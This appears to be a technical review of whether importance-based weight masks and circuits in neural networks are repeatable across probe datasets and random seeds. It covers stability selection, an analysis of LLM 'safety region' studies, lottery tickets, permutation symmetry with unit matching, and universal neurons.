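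The method comes with a bound on mistakes. Let p be the number of variables, q the average number that one run selects, π the threshold, and V the number of irrelevant variables that get through. Then

expected V ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 variables, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most 400 / 800, or 0.5. For a mask that covers 1% of a model's weights, at the same threshold, the expected number is at most 0.01 / 0.8, or 1.25%, of the mask's usual size.

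That figure is too optimistic for a neural network. The proof assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected by mistake, but weights in some layers score much higher than weights elsewhere. It also assumes a clear line between relevant and irrelevant variables, which importance scores don't provide. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the second assumption with a variant of the method. Its bounds apply to the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability under the original procedure, so they don't require knowing which variables are relevant.

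A frequency threshold can exclude both of two near-duplicates. If the method selects one thermometer in half of the subsamples and the other in the rest, both have a frequency of 0.5 and fall below a threshold of 0.6, even though temperature predicts sales very well. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also recording how often the method selects at least one member of a related group, which here would be every time. For a network, the group could be all the weights of one neuron, or a cluster of neurons that respond to the same inputs.

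### Ten searches for a safety region

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the repeatability check on language models. Several research groups have described "safety regions", parts of a model that supposedly control whether it refuses harmful requests, and some hope to protect safety training by freezing them. Li and colleagues argue that if such a region is a real property of the model, a method should find the same region from different collections of harmful requests.

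They tested four methods. One ranks individual weights by their SNIP or Wanda scores and keeps the top few percent of each matrix. SafeNeuron removes one row or column of a matrix at a time, measures how much the model's internal signals change, and keeps the rows and columns that rank high on every harmful request in the dataset. NLSR trains LoRA matrices that make the model safer and keeps the largest 20% of their entries. SafeLayer looks for a run of layers in the middle of the model.

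For each of the first three methods, they built ten datasets of equal size, one taken from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a public collection of harmful questions. They ran each method on three or four models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap, which they call IoU (intersection over union), across all ten sets of weights at once. They also identified the weights that scored highest for harmless instructions, which they call the utility region. They removed these from every safety set and calculated the IoU again.

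| Method | What it selects | Examples per dataset | IoU of ten sets | IoU without utility region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA entries | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different models and cut-offs. On Llama 2 7B, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 with the top 1% of weights to 0.42 with the top 9%, and Wanda's rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

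SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first worked when Li and colleagues tested it. They compared the model's internal signals for pairs of harmless requests with those for pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. The two kinds of pair began to diverge at similar middle layers in all ten datasets. The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a range of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original evaluation code was not available, so they classified the answers with GPT-4, which agreed closely with a human rater. They could not reproduce the published refusal counts. Across three sets of innocent questions, the upper boundary for Llama 2 was layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the set and on which of several peaks one picked.

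Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset. Their conclusion is right for SafeLayer's exact boundaries. The NLSR figures are hard to interpret because the method trains new LoRA matrices before ranking their entries, so the figures reflect differences between training runs as well as between probe datasets. The results for SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron come from unchanged models, but calculating IoU across ten sets makes these methods look less consistent than they are.

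### Why ten sets overlap less than two

*Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) describes two ways to score the overlap of more than two sets. One averages the overlaps of all the pairs, and the other compares all the sets at once. The results can be very different. A ten-way IoU is the number of weights that appear in all ten sets divided by the number that appear in at least one, so adding another set can lower it but never raise it.

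Suppose that every set has the same size, that a fraction c of each set is a fixed core, and that the remaining weights never appear in more than one set. The IoU of n sets is then

IoU = c / (c + n(1 − c)).

With a core of 80%, it falls like this:

| Number of sets | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The method is equally repeatable in every column, and any two sets share 80% of their weights. SNIP's 0.29 for Llama 2 is the value for ten sets. Solving the formula for c gives

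c = n × IoU / (1 + (n − 1) × IoU),

so SNIP's range of 0.28 to 0.46 is compatible with a core of 80% to 89%, and Wanda's range with a core of 92% to 96%.

These are the largest cores that the figures allow. In reality, some non-core weights will appear in several sets, which makes the core smaller. In the extreme case, where every non-core weight is missing from just one set, an IoU of 0.29 means a core of only 31%, but the sets are then even more alike, and two of them share about 92% of their weights on average. However the non-core weights are distributed, an average pair from ten equal-sized sets with an IoU of 0.29 must share at least about two-thirds of its weights. Random masks of this density would share 1%, and differences between layers can't explain the gap because SNIP takes the same fraction of every matrix here.

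So SNIP finds largely the same weights each time, but that doesn't show that those weights have much to do with safety. Ranking weights by magnitude alone would score a perfect 1, because it ignores the probe data, yet the resulting set would not be specific to safety. Half of Wanda's formula is magnitude, which probably explains some of its lead over SNIP.

The effect of removing the utility region supports the same conclusion. At a 1% cut-off for both regions, Wanda's IoU on the smaller Llama 2 model fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Li and colleagues take such drops as a sign that safety and utility are entangled, and that the part specific to safety is even less consistent. The drops are convincing evidence of entanglement, but the IoU alone doesn't show that the safety-specific part is less consistent, because removing weights from the core lowers the IoU even if the rest of each set is unchanged.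 If the core makes up 80% of each of ten sets, removing half of it and nothing else lowers their IoU from 0.29 to 0.17, yet the remaining sets still share two-thirds of their weights. SNIP's IoU fell by a similar amount, from 0.29 to 0.18, with the top 1% for safety and the top 2% for utility.

### Noise, or a different question

Two probe datasets can give different sets of weights for two reasons. The method may be noisy, so two samples of the same kind of request give different sets. Or the datasets may contain different kinds of request, and the model may use different weights for them. More examples reduce the noise but don't remove differences between kinds of request.

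Nine of Li and colleagues' ten datasets come from one collection and are almost identical in average meaning, as measured by a separate language model. The tenth, from the method's original paper, differs slightly. Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with the utility region removed. The last dataset lowered the IoU by 3.3% when it was one of the nine, but by 23.7%, to 0.19, when it was the dataset from the original paper. In the fixed-core calculation, a typical tenth set would lower it by about 8%. Every pair that included the dataset from the original paper also had an IoU at least 0.10 below that of any other pair. Much of the disagreement in this case therefore comes from the choice of source.

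They then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda they used five: cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. The closer two topics were in meaning, the more the sets found for them overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations are uncertain because five topics make only ten pairs, and each topic appears in four of them. For SafeNeuron, with twelve kinds of harm, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

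A model might refuse drug requests and hacking requests through partly different mechanisms. But a weight that helps it recognise drug names will also score high on drug requests, even if it plays no part in refusal. Removing the utility region hardly changed the correlations, but the harmless instructions were general, and few were probably about drugs or hacking. A better control would use harmless questions on the same topics, such as how a pharmacist checks a dose.

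Searches for circuits can also give different results on an unchanged model. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that together perform a task, so overlap between circuits is measured over connections instead of single weights. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits repeatedly in three small language models. They made 100 new datasets from each original one by drawing examples at random with replacement, which repeats some examples and leaves out others. The resulting circuits had a mean pairwise Jaccard of 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.80.

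Rewording the prompts disturbs the circuits less than resampling them, which seems odd, but the two averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks, in which the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. Some of their circuits are also so small that a single differing connection lowers the Jaccard noticeably. If two circuits have six connections each and share five, their Jaccard is 0.71.

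Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate noise from real differences more cleanly. To measure noise, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, keeping the sentence pattern, or template, fixed. Calculating the scores more carefully gave overlaps at least as high as the standard method's, and often higher, so some of the instability comes from the scoring and can be avoided.

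Wu and colleagues then varied the template, finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. More data would not make the two groups' circuits overlap. A search that pools both kinds of prompt will return a blend that shifts with their proportions. In one case, a circuit found on one prompt was used to encourage plural verbs on another, but it encouraged singular verbs instead.

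Even the very sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained use different circuits for different templates of the same task, including the quotation-mark task. These circuits overlap more in sparser models, but so do circuits for unrelated tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the sparser models have merged their methods for one task or just reuse the same few components for everything.

### Running the check before comparing models

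A fair comparison of two models splits the probe data at random into halves A and B and scores both models on each half, giving four sets of important weights. The overlap between a model's own two sets is its repeatability, which has to be measured separately for the changed model because training can make scores noisier. The original model's set from half A is then compared with the changed model's set from half B. If the repeatabilities are 85% and 83% and the overlap between models is 82%, there is little sign of change. If the overlap between models is 50%, the set of important weights has changed.

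A comparison between two models should score each model on a different half of the data. If both are scored on the same half, chance features of that sample affect both sets in similar ways, and the overlap between models can even exceed the repeatability. Both halves should have the same mix of topics and templates, and repeating the whole exercise separately for each kind of request also helps.

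If repeatability is low, the first remedy is more probe data. Eswar and colleagues compared small and large samples and showed that masks from a handful of examples can be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have a mean pairwise Jaccard of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resampled datasets, to be called stable. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard of 0.8 share about 89% of their members. Models can still be compared if the figure is lower, but only a large change will be distinguishable from noise.

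Another remedy is to keep only the members that the method finds consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a relative of stability selection. They delete each probe example with a fixed probability, search for the circuit in what remains, and repeat. A component that enters the circuit in more than a fraction τ of the runs is in, one that stays out in more than τ of the runs is out, and the method makes no decision about the rest. With high statistical confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any r insertions, deletions or replacements of probe examples, where

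r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down.

With a deletion probability of 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks, the circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The procedure needs only a search method that returns a mask, so it could also work on single weights. But its guarantee covers only a few changed examples and would not extend to replacing a dataset about cybercrime with one about drugs.

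## Networks trained from different seeds: are the same positions important?

When two networks start from different seeds, their sets of important weights should overlap about as much as random sets of the same size, even if both networks learned the same computation, because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. To find out whether the networks differ in more than the order of their units, we first have to match the units of one to the units of the other.

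### Swapping two hidden units

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds the results. If the total is negative, the unit replaces it with zero. It then multiplies the total by its outgoing weight and sends the result to the output.

| | From input 1 | From input 2 | To the output |
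|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If both inputs are 1, unit 1 produces 3.1 and unit 2 produces 0.7, so the output is 2.0 × 3.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 6.48. Swapping the two rows gives each unit all of the other's weights. This only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the output stays the same for any inputs. The incoming and outgoing weights have to move together, because swapping only the incoming weights would change the output to 2.0 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 3.1 = 2.64.

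The two largest weights, 3.0 and 2.0, belong to unit 1 before the exchange and to unit 2 after it. Read row by row, the mask that marks them changes from 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The two masks mark no position in common, but the network computes the same function.

This property is called permutation symmetry. In a layer of h units, any of the h units can go first, any of the remaining h − 1 can go second, and so on, which gives

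h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 2 × 1

equivalent orderings. There are 6 orderings for three units and 3,628,800 for ten, and for 512 units the number has 1,167 digits. The orderings of separate layers multiply. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a network with three such layers, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than about 10^82.

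### Why overlap at chance is the expected result

Training normally draws the starting weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution and updates them by the same rule. A run is therefore equally likely to produce a given network or the same network with the units in its hidden layers reordered. Averaged over seeds, every position in a matrix between two hidden layers is equally likely to be in the important subset. The expected overlap between two independent runs is therefore at chance level, which is the fraction of that matrix's weights that are in the subset.

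The argument holds for any score that doesn't depend on how the units are numbered, including magnitude, Wanda, SNIP and the other scores described earlier. It also holds no matter how similar the two networks are, so chance-level overlap is not evidence that they solve the task in different ways.

The first layer is an exception because inputs have a fixed order, so the top left pixel of an image is the same input in every run. If the corners of the images are always blank, the weights attached to those pixels will tend to be unimportant in both networks, and the important subsets in the first layer will overlap more than the density predicts. The same applies to the outputs and to positions inside the small filters that image networks slide across a picture, which also have a fixed order. A fair baseline for these layers shuffles only the hidden units.

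The argument also fails for two runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the order of the data, because their positions correspond. How much their important positions overlap has to be measured.

### Winning tickets

Much of the evidence on seeds comes from research on pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for small parts of a network that could learn a task without the rest. Their procedure has five steps:

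1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest remaining weights to zero, typically 20% of them, and record the survivors in a mask.
4. Return each surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the survivors alone, then go back to step 3.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, or about 11% after ten rounds. Frankle and Carbin call the remaining weights a winning ticket if they reach the full network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. The importance score here is a weight's magnitude at the end of training, so a ticket isn't specific to one behaviour.

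They then kept a ticket's mask and drew new random starting weights for it. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the original tickets matched the full network's accuracy with as few as 3.6% of the weights. With new starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights were left. At that size, the original ticket also learned 2.5 times faster than the one with new starting weights. The result was less clear in two of their larger networks, where moderately pruned masks did well at first even with new starting weights.

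For deeper networks, resetting to the initial weights did not work well. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) changes step 4 so that the surviving weights are reset to their values from early in training. This is called rewinding, and most later work uses it.

Permutation symmetry could explain why the positions in a winning ticket seem to lose their value without their starting weights. New starting weights give each unit a new role, so a mask that kept the right inputs for a quotation-mark detector may now apply to a unit that will detect something else. The pattern of connections could still be useful if each part were applied to the right unit.

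*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) shows how a mask depends on its starting weights in a very small model. The study located the places where the full network eventually encoded a feature, and checked whether the masked starting weights there were already within one error of a suitable pattern. This was true of 67% of the places with a winning ticket's mask, 46% with a random mask of the same size, and 77% with a ticket rewound to an early point in training. In this model, then, the ticket keeps connections that were nearly right from the start, and another seed would put those connections elsewhere.

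The number of weights a mask keeps in each layer doesn't depend on the order of the units. In *One ticket to win them all* (2019), Morcos, Paganini and colleagues gave networks new random weights and compared a ticket's original mask with two shuffled versions. Shuffling the mask within each layer lowered accuracy somewhat, while shuffling it across the whole network lowered it far more. A good part of a mask's benefit therefore comes from the share of weights it keeps in each layer. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight. In two image networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, masks shuffled within layers came close to the winning ticket's accuracy. The gap was largest in a small vision transformer, so matching only the share of weights kept in each layer may be a poorer substitute for the full mask in that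 kind of model.

### The same ticket on different data

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a ticket found on one dataset works on another. They used six image datasets, including house numbers, clothing, everyday objects and places, and two types of network, VGG19 and ResNet50. They pruned 20% of the remaining weights in each of 30 rounds, then trained the resulting tickets on the other datasets. They gave the output layer new random weights each time because the datasets have different numbers of categories.

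Tickets from the two largest datasets, ImageNet and Places365, did nearly as well on every dataset as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. The number of categories mattered as well as the number of images. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 both have 50,000 training images, but tickets from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, transferred better. VGG19 tickets also worked when Morcos and colleagues switched between two common training algorithms.

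The experiment transferred the starting weights along with the mask, so it tested the effect of changing the data, not the seed. It doesn't show that a network has one set of important positions that suits any task, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that. The weights had also been trained briefly, for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on the smaller datasets and three on the two largest, so some of the benefit may come from that training.

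The experiment also measured the tickets' accuracy, not how much their weights overlapped. An ImageNet ticket can work well on CIFAR-10 even if pruning on CIFAR-10 would have selected quite different weights. All the tasks involved classifying natural images, and Morcos and colleagues warn that tickets may not transfer to other kinds of data.

### Five starting points, five runs each

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, measured overlap directly. They drew five sets of starting weights and ran the full pruning procedure five times from each, without fixing other sources of randomness, such as which examples went into which batch. They tested a small image network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and a small ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each set of starting weights gives ten pairs of runs, so there were 50 pairs for each combination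 of network and dataset.

Masks from different starting weights overlapped about as much as they would by chance, as the symmetry argument implies. More surprisingly, masks from the same starting weights did too. When Grosse and Backes repeated the experiment with some of the randomness in training fixed, the overlap rose well above chance in most layers.

| Network and layer | Chance | Same start, randomness free | Same start, randomness partly fixed |
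|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, layer 3 | 10% | about 10% | about 30% |
| Clothing, layer 4 | 10% | about 10% | 30–40% |
| CIFAR-10, layer 3 | 5% | about 5% | 10–20% |
| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 5% | about 5% | 15–25% |
| ResNet18, layer 12 | 2.5% | 0–5% | 2.5–15% |

When the randomness was partly fixed, even masks from networks trained on different datasets overlapped somewhat more than chance. In the fourth layer, masks for clothing images and masks for other images shared 7.5% to 15% of their weights, compared with 5% by chance.

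The chance levels stated for the clothing and CIFAR-10 results need checking, because they look like half of what they should be. The clothing results are labelled as 80% pruned, so the masks should keep 20% of the weights and the chance overlap should also be 20%, but the stated level is 10%. The CIFAR-10 labels imply that the masks keep 10% of the weights, but the stated level is 5%. Dividing the overlap by the combined size of the two masks could explain the halving, but it would also give a chance level of 25% for masks that keep half the weights, and Grosse and Backes correctly give 50%.

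More likely, some of the labels are off by one pruning step. The steps for the small network were 50%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, and the stated chance levels fit the step after the one on the label. The text also gives 95% for the CIFAR-10 masks, which are labelled 90%. If so, each overlap is still paired with the right chance level, and the comparison between them is sound. A separate check on the larger masks supports this. Five random masks that each keep half the weights should have about 6% (0.5⁴) of each mask in common, and the reported figures are roughly 7% to 10%.

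A comparison within single runs gives a more serious reason to doubt the result for identical starting weights. Grosse and Backes also ranked the surviving weights by size at the start and end of a run and compared the two rankings. In the small clothing network, the correlations were scattered around zero when the randomness was not fixed, but above 0.65 in every layer when it was partly fixed. Fixing the batches makes several runs see the same data in the same order, but it should hardly affect how far a single run moves from its own starting weights.

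The two results would make sense if the runs in the first experiment did not actually begin from the saved weights, or did not return to them after pruning. This would also explain why accuracy was higher with the randomness partly fixed, since tickets do worse with the wrong starting weights. This is only a conjecture, but Tscheschner and colleagues, whose networks also shared their starting weights, found a Jaccard overlap about ten times the chance level. The claim that overlap falls to chance even from identical starting weights therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

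Grosse and Backes also considered whether their tickets might be the same network with its units in a different order. They rejected the idea because reordering units can't change a network's output, and no two tickets gave identical outputs. This rules out only exact symmetry. If two networks had the same units in different orders, but with small differences in the weights, their outputs would be similar but not identical. Testing for approximate symmetry requires matching the units before comparing the masks.

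### Matching the units of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues describe several ways to match the units. The easiest to picture uses activations, the values that units produce. We run networks A and B on the same inputs and record how similar each unit in A is to each unit in the same layer of B. Suppose a layer has three units with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
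| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If we match the most similar pair first, A1 goes with B1, then A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total similarity of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.8. Matching A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.3, the highest possible total. Finding the best one-to-one matching is called the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it quickly without trying all h! orderings.

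Once we have the matching, we reorder B's units to follow A's by moving the rows of one weight matrix and the corresponding columns of the next, as in the two-unit example. B still computes the same function, but we can now compare its positions with A's.

Another method matches units by their weights and needs no data. The best matching is harder to find exactly, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find even a roughly optimal matching, unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. They improve the matching one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

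They check the result by blending the two networks. For a fraction t between 0 and 1, they multiply A's weights by 1 − t and B's by t, add them, and measure the loss L of the blend. The barrier is

maximum over t of L((1 − t)A + tB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

If the barrier is near zero, the blended networks work about as well as the originals. Two networks from different seeds normally have a high barrier before matching. Matching reduced it to zero for handwritten digits and for sufficiently wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, and by 67% on ImageNet. Narrow networks still had a clear barrier, but this may only be because the method didn't find a better matching.

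A low barrier doesn't prove that the individual weights agree. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives an example of two matrices whose weights are far apart but whose outputs can be close, depending on the inputs. The barrier therefore tests whether two networks are compatible, and finding out whether the same positions are important also requires comparing their masks.

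Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that reordering is only one of the changes that leave the function of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, intact. One can also rotate the stream of signals that runs through all the layers, with suitable adjustments elsewhere. By accounting for these symmetries, they found the first paths with a low or zero barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a common pattern in which straight paths between the raw weights usually fail, but often work once the symmetries are accounted for.

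Rotation complicates work with masks because it can spread an important weight over many positions, whereas reordering only moves it to a new one. For example, a unit that uses only the first of two signals has weights (1, 0). Rotating the signals by 45 degrees changes the equivalent weights to about (0.71, 0.71), so two weights are now important instead of one. A given list of positions in one transformer may therefore have no corresponding list in a transformer trained from a different seed.

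### Moving a mask to another network

If differences in unit order explain why a ticket's mask fails with new starting weights, reordering the mask should help. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) tested this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They trained two networks, A and B, independently, found a mask by pruning A, and matched B's units to A's. They then rewound B to an early point in training, applied A's mask and trained the remaining weights.

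With its units matched to A's, B reached its full accuracy when the mask kept only about 7% of the weights, but without matching it fell short at every level of pruning. Sharma and colleagues also compared A's mask with a simpler one, made by ranking B's own trained weights once and deleting the smallest. A's mask preserved full accuracy at densities where the simpler mask no longer did. So in this network, the important positions carried over between seeds in a useful way once the units were matched.

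Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested the idea more widely. They trained dense networks A and B from different random weights, pruned A in rounds of 20%, and matched the two networks' units by their activations. They then reordered A's mask to fit B and trained B from an early checkpoint with the reordered mask. For comparison, they trained B with A's mask in its original order, and A with its own mask. They used VGG11, ResNet20 at four widths, and ResNet50.

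The table gives test accuracy in percent for masks that keep 10% of the weights. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the accuracy gap between the unordered mask and the original ticket that reordering closes. The checkpoint is from epoch 50, or epoch 25 for ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | B, A's mask as it is | B, A's mask reordered | A, its own mask | Gap closed |
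|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 95% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 35% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 40% |
| ResNet20, 4 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 44% |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 50% |
| ResNet20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 65% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 64.8 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 27% |

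Reordering helped in every case, but only VGG11 came close to the original ticket. On ImageNet, nearly three-quarters of the gap remained. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the matching was poor there, because they used only a small part of the training data for it and the barrier stayed high.

The unordered mask usually finished within a few points of the others, which is better than one might expect. For B, it is A's pattern with the units assigned at random, so it still has the right number of weights in each layer. Adnan and colleagues did not include a mask shuffled within layers, so we can't tell how much of the unordered mask's accuracy comes from the number of weights per layer alone.

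Adnan and colleagues attribute the effect of width to better matching, since the barrier between A and B also falls as the networks get wider. The choice of mask also matters less in a wide network. A ResNet20 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many weights, so 10% of them is still about 25 times as many as the whole narrow network has. This may be why even the unordered mask lost only 2.4 points at that width, compared with 5.9 in the narrow network. But it doesn't obviously explain why reordering also closed a larger share of the gap, so better matching probably plays a part.

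The phrase "from random initialization" in the paper's title needs some qualification, because B had already trained for 50 of its 200 epochs, and learned a good deal, when Adnan and colleagues applied the mask. When they applied it to B's untrained weights instead, reordering made little difference. In the narrow ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 58.8% with the unordered mask, 59.3% with the reordered one, and 59.8% for the original ticket. Even A's own mask does poorly from untrained weights, so there is little lost accuracy for reordering to recover.

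The method also requires a second dense training run, because it matches B's units after B has finished training. B then returns to its early checkpoint and trains again with the mask. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to understand why tickets fail to transfer, not to reduce the computation needed for training. They also found that B can be matched before it has finished training, which would reduce the extra computation. For someone who has to train B in full anyway, moving a mask can still take less work than a new search, because pruning to 10% takes about ten rounds, each of which lasted 50 epochs in the smaller networks.

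### What stays different after matching

A network trained with a reordered mask still behaves differently from the original. Adnan and colleagues trained five narrow ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 with reordered versions of one mask and different random starting weights. On average, two of these networks gave different answers for 10.7% of the test images. The figure was 9.3% for five networks that each went through the whole pruning procedure from a different seed, and only 3.5% for repeated runs of the original ticket from the same starting weights. Matching the positions recovered part of the accuracy, but the networks' individual answers were no more alike than those of networks with separately found masks.

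The matching is not unique either. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, and matched both A and B to C, which indirectly paired each unit of A with a unit of B. These pairs were not similar to those from matching A and B directly, as they would be if each unit had one true counterpart in every other network. Making the networks wider did not make the two sets of pairs more similar. The barrier between A and B was also much higher with the indirect matching, although it fell with width. Some units may have several plausible partners, or none, in which case "the same unit in another network" has no exact meaning.

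The most direct answer would be the overlap between important subsets found independently in two networks, before and after matching their units, but none of these experiments measures it. The experiments show that A's positions are useful in B, but other positions in B might work just as well. Once the units are matched, the overlap is straightforward to measure by finding a mask in each network, reordering one mask to align with the other, and comparing them.

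But the usual chance level is too low for this comparison. The matching procedure picks the best of an enormous number of orderings, and some orderings will line up large weights by accident. Suppose two unrelated networks each have two units, like the example at the start of this section, and each has its important weights in one randomly chosen unit. The important units are in the same position half the time. If we reorder the units to get the best fit, they are in the same position every time, so the overlap is 100% even though the networks are unrelated.

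The risk is greatest when magnitude determines both the matching and the mask. Sharma and colleagues found that matching by weights relies mainly on the large ones. Deleting the smallest weights didn't harm the matching, but deleting the same number at random did. Matching by activations reduces the problem, because it doesn't directly reward overlap between large weights. A better baseline is to shuffle the weights inside each matrix of B, match the shuffled network to A in the same way, and measure the overlap again. Only overlap beyond that level is evidence that the two seeds led to the same important weights.

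## Comparing roles instead of positions: neurons, heads and circuits

We can compare two networks from different seeds without matching their weights. We run both on the same text, record what their parts do, and look for parts that behave alike. Only a few percent of individual neurons have a clear counterpart in another network. Attention heads are harder to judge, and an algorithm can recur even when different parts carry it out.

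### Neurons that respond to the same text

A neuron's activations on a long text form a list of numbers, one per token. If two neurons in different networks respond to the same words, their lists rise and fall together, so their correlation is close to 1. We compare each neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, so their numbering doesn't matter.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size and averaged the four correlations.

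The best of nearly 100,000 correlations will be well above zero by luck, so they subtracted a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again for the best match. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons. If a neuron matches a mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, it has no specific counterpart. The score is

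excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among mixtures.

For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four other models are 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.79, the average is 0.81. With a baseline of 0.25, the excess is 0.56. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they say this threshold has no principled basis.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, which is similar in size to Pythia-160M. By this standard, 96% to 99% of neurons in these models have no counterpart.

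The figure depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, with 5 million tokens. These are the shares of neurons that passed:

| Excess correlation above | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
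| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were.

If a neuron has no counterpart in the other network, that network may still do the same job using several neurons. Several neurons can also share the same best match, so the matching isn't strictly one-to-one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text.

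Many universal neurons have simple roles. Some respond to one word, others to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to that letter and to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, so a mask based on magnitude would probably include a disproportionate number of them.

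It is less certain whether the universal neurons also have the most effect on the model's predictions. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it is hard to believe that removing them all would have so little effect. Their description of the method calls these neurons a control group, so they may have ablated a smaller sample. The result needs checking before it is used as evidence that the universal neurons matter most.

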